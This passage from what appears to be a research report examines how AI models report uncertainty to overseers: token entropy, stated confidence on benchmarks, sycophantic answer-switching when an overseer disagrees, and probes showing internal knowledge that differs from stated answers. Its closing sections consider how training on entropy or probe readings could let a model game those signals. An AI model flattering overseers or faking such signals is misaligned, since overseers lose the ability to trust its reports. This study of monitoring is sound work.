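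Another weakness of the sample is that one of the four models also classified many of the answers as right or wrong, although Mason agreed with 75 of the 80 classifications he reviewed. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the signal, since made-up answers have higher entropy than facts in one figure but are described as having lower entropy in another. However, Mason and Anand found that entropy separated the two classes in five further models of up to 671 billion parameters, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.88.

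Entropy also fails in predictable cases. Models produced invented citations more fluently than real ones, so entropy was lower for the invented ones. A model that has learned to answer "I don't know" does so with low entropy, as it does when stating a familiar fact.

### Newer and larger models

The reversal doesn't seem to hold for frontier models. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the authors of stories, papers, comments and reviews, and state their confidence. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon named the right person 16.7% of the time. When it stated a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 52.8% of the time, which leaves an accuracy of about 2% for its other answers.

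The size of the stated confidence figures was less reliable than their order. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% but was right 5% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude models were underconfident. Wrong names given with at least 80% confidence made up 5.1% of DeepSeek's answers and 0.3% of Claude Fable 5.2's.

Results are worse on other tasks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering by AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost every answer a confidence of at least 90%. In one condition, 123 answers had an average confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. The confidence of small models can be even less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that give nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. An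 overseer therefore has to measure how well a particular model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on a particular kind of question.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private questions with four options each. Always stating 25% and guessing would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one person who took the test, but five models did worse than 0.1875.

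A quarter of the questions, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on 1 April 2026, were in a category called "unknowable". The models tended to state 25% confidence on these, although the better ones picked the right option far more than a quarter of the time. The instructions may have encouraged the 25% figure by defining it as guessing at random.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues class a question as unknowable if answering it takes direct access to the object or event. Somebody in Madrid knows the colour of the kiosk, so the model's doubt is ignorance, and in the second part of a fuller report the model should predict that a photograph would remove it.

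Words are a poor substitute for numbers. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model's stated confidence may reflect a learned communication style rather than what it knows.

### Changing an answer because the overseer disagrees

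A model's confidence report is of little use if it changes whenever the overseer objects. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated more confidence when it was right than when it was wrong, but it backed down very readily when a user contradicted it.

A model may give way because it is unsure, and so has some reason to listen, rather than to flatter. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate doubt from flattery. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions with ten options, up to 100 times each, and measured the model's doubt by the entropy of its answers. They then offered four of the options, let the model choose one, suggested a fifth option that was always wrong, and asked the model to keep its answer or switch. They counted a model as certain if it had given the same answer every time. The table shows how often the models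 switched, averaged over all seven.

| Subject | All questions | Model certain | Model unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Doubt made switching more likely. On business questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 switched 13.9% of the time when certain and 29.9% when unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests overestimate sycophancy because they also count switches made when the model was unsure. The overestimate is small, since leaving out those cases lowers the average rate by only two or three percentage points. The models still sometimes abandoned answers they had given every time.

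A model can give the same answer 100 times without having good grounds for it. The models answered without reasoning first, and the entropy came from the ten-option version of each question, whereas the models faced pressure on the four-option version. Citing an authority, such as an attending physician, generally made the models switch answers more often, which can be reasonable because a physician's opinion is evidence about a diagnosis.

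The third part of the report allows a sharper test. Suppose the model gives a program a 99% chance of having a bug, and also predicts with 95% probability that the overseer will call the program sound. Together these imply at least a 99% − 5% = 94% chance that the program has a bug and the overseer calls it sound. If the overseer does call it sound, the model's probability of a bug should therefore still be at least 0.94/0.95, or 98.9%. A model that drops to 60% can't be learning from the verdict, because its 99% already allowed for that verdict. If the overseer also points out a lock in the code that makes the timing fault harmless, the model has new information, and a large drop may be right.

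### When the inside and the answer differ

A model may also answer wrongly even when its internal activations contain the right information. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) studied this with 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, which lacked a necessary fact or contained a contradiction. One problem asked how many licence plates begin with two different letters, but also required those letters to be the same. Llama-3.1-8B still answered 1170.

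They trained two probes on each of seven models, one to predict whether a problem was solvable and the other to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable. On the licence plates, the first probe read "unsolvable" and the second read "solved". Across all problems, the first probe's AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.872 and the second's from 0.831 to 0.937.

Telling a model that a problem might be unsolvable made it much more likely to give that answer, and rarely led it to reject solvable problems. In 19% to 35% of the unsolvable cases, the hint changed the second probe's reading but not the first's, and the reverse happened in 7% to 18%. This suggests that the hint mostly affected which answers the models were ready to give. An overseer can easily apply this by stating in the question that "nobody can know" is an acceptable answer.

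"Knowledge" may be too strong a word for what the first probe detects. It was trained on the correct labels, so it may respond to traces of the editing that made a problem unsolvable. In Llama it was only moderately better than chance, and in most models the two probes overlapped considerably. Xiros and colleagues tested only maths, and their unsolvable problems aren't unpredictable in the sense used here, because someone could supply a missing fact and a contradictory problem has no answer to predict.

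### Training a model to state its doubt

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used factual questions with known answers to train models to report doubt in two ways. In the first, the model ended each answer with a confidence p and received a reward of 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. This is a form of the Brier score, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right.

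The training cut Llama-3.1-8B's Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. At that accuracy, a model that always stated 35.8% confidence would score 0.230, so the trained model had learned to give its better answers more confidence than its worse ones, not just to lower its confidence overall. In a separate comparison, the share of wrong answers with more than 50% confidence fell from 88.5% to 3.2%.

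In the second method, the model could print an "uncertain" marker while it was still reasoning. Without the marker, a right answer scored 5 points and a wrong one lost 2. With the marker, a right answer scored 3.5 points and a wrong one scored 0. If the model has a chance q of being right, its average score is 7q − 2 without the marker and 3.5q with it, so the marker raises the average score when q is below 57%. The marker therefore gives a coarse version of the first part of the report, and it can also show where in the reasoning the trouble began.

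Either signal can trigger a search for documents, but neither indicates whether a search would help. In a baseline tested by Guo, Gu and colleagues, searching on every question raised the share of exactly correct answers from 23.4% to 34.0% on the HotpotQA dataset but lowered it from 54.8% to 43.0% on TriviaQA. The second part of the report would have to predict whether searching would help or hurt.

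The paper also reports that training reduced "epistemic" errors from 92.4% of all errors to 34.9%, with "aleatoric" errors making up the rest. Here the labels describe the tone of the answer rather than the source of the error. A language model labeled a wrong answer epistemic if its reasoning was assertive and aleatoric if it hedged. In one "aleatoric" example, the model gives 1704 as the year Spanish Town became Jamaica's capital, with 5% confidence, when the recorded answer is 1534. Anyone could look that date up, so the error comes from ignorance even though the model hedged. The training made the model more candid about its ignorance, which is valuable, but it didn't change errors caused by ignorance into unpredictable ones.

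### Whether training would spoil the internal signals

If token entropy or a probe shows doubt that the model doesn't state, a developer may be tempted to use that signal as a reward. Mason and Anand argue that entropy is hard to fake, because a model computes it together with the answer and can't tune it separately under standard training. They leave open whether training aimed at the signal could break the connection between entropy and the answer.

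A model can lower its entropy just by becoming more confident in the answer it already prefers. If it moves from 60% and 40% on two options to 99% and 1%, its entropy falls from 0.971 bits to 0.081. Training on human preferences already does something like this. Kadavath and colleagues found that it left a model's probabilities miscalibrated, although a single adjustment to the sharpness of all its predictions mostly fixed them. A reward on entropy itself could distort the probabilities more for some kinds of question than for others, and then no single adjustment would fix them all.

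Probes have a similar weakness. When Xiros and colleagues shifted the activations of Gemma and Llama models along the directions their probes used, the readings changed, but the models did not give up on unsolvable problems more often. In such a model, training that rewarded a higher probe reading could raise the reading without making the answers more honest.

Training a model's stated confidence against outcomes looks safer. After Guo, Gu and colleagues trained their model to state its confidence, its activations had almost the same geometry as before. Training with the marker changed the later layers more, but a newly fitted probe on a middle layer could still predict which of the marked answers were wrong, with an AUC of 0.74. Neither result shows that a probe fitted before training would still work afterwards, so a developer should recheck any such probe after training, using new questions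 with known answers.

A developer who still wants to teach a model to report its internal signals could freeze a copy before training, read the signals from that copy, and reward the model being trained for stating what they indicate. The model couldn't increase its reward by altering its own activations, because the target comes from the copy. But the copy's signals would miss whatever the model learned later, and any errors the probe made would carry over.
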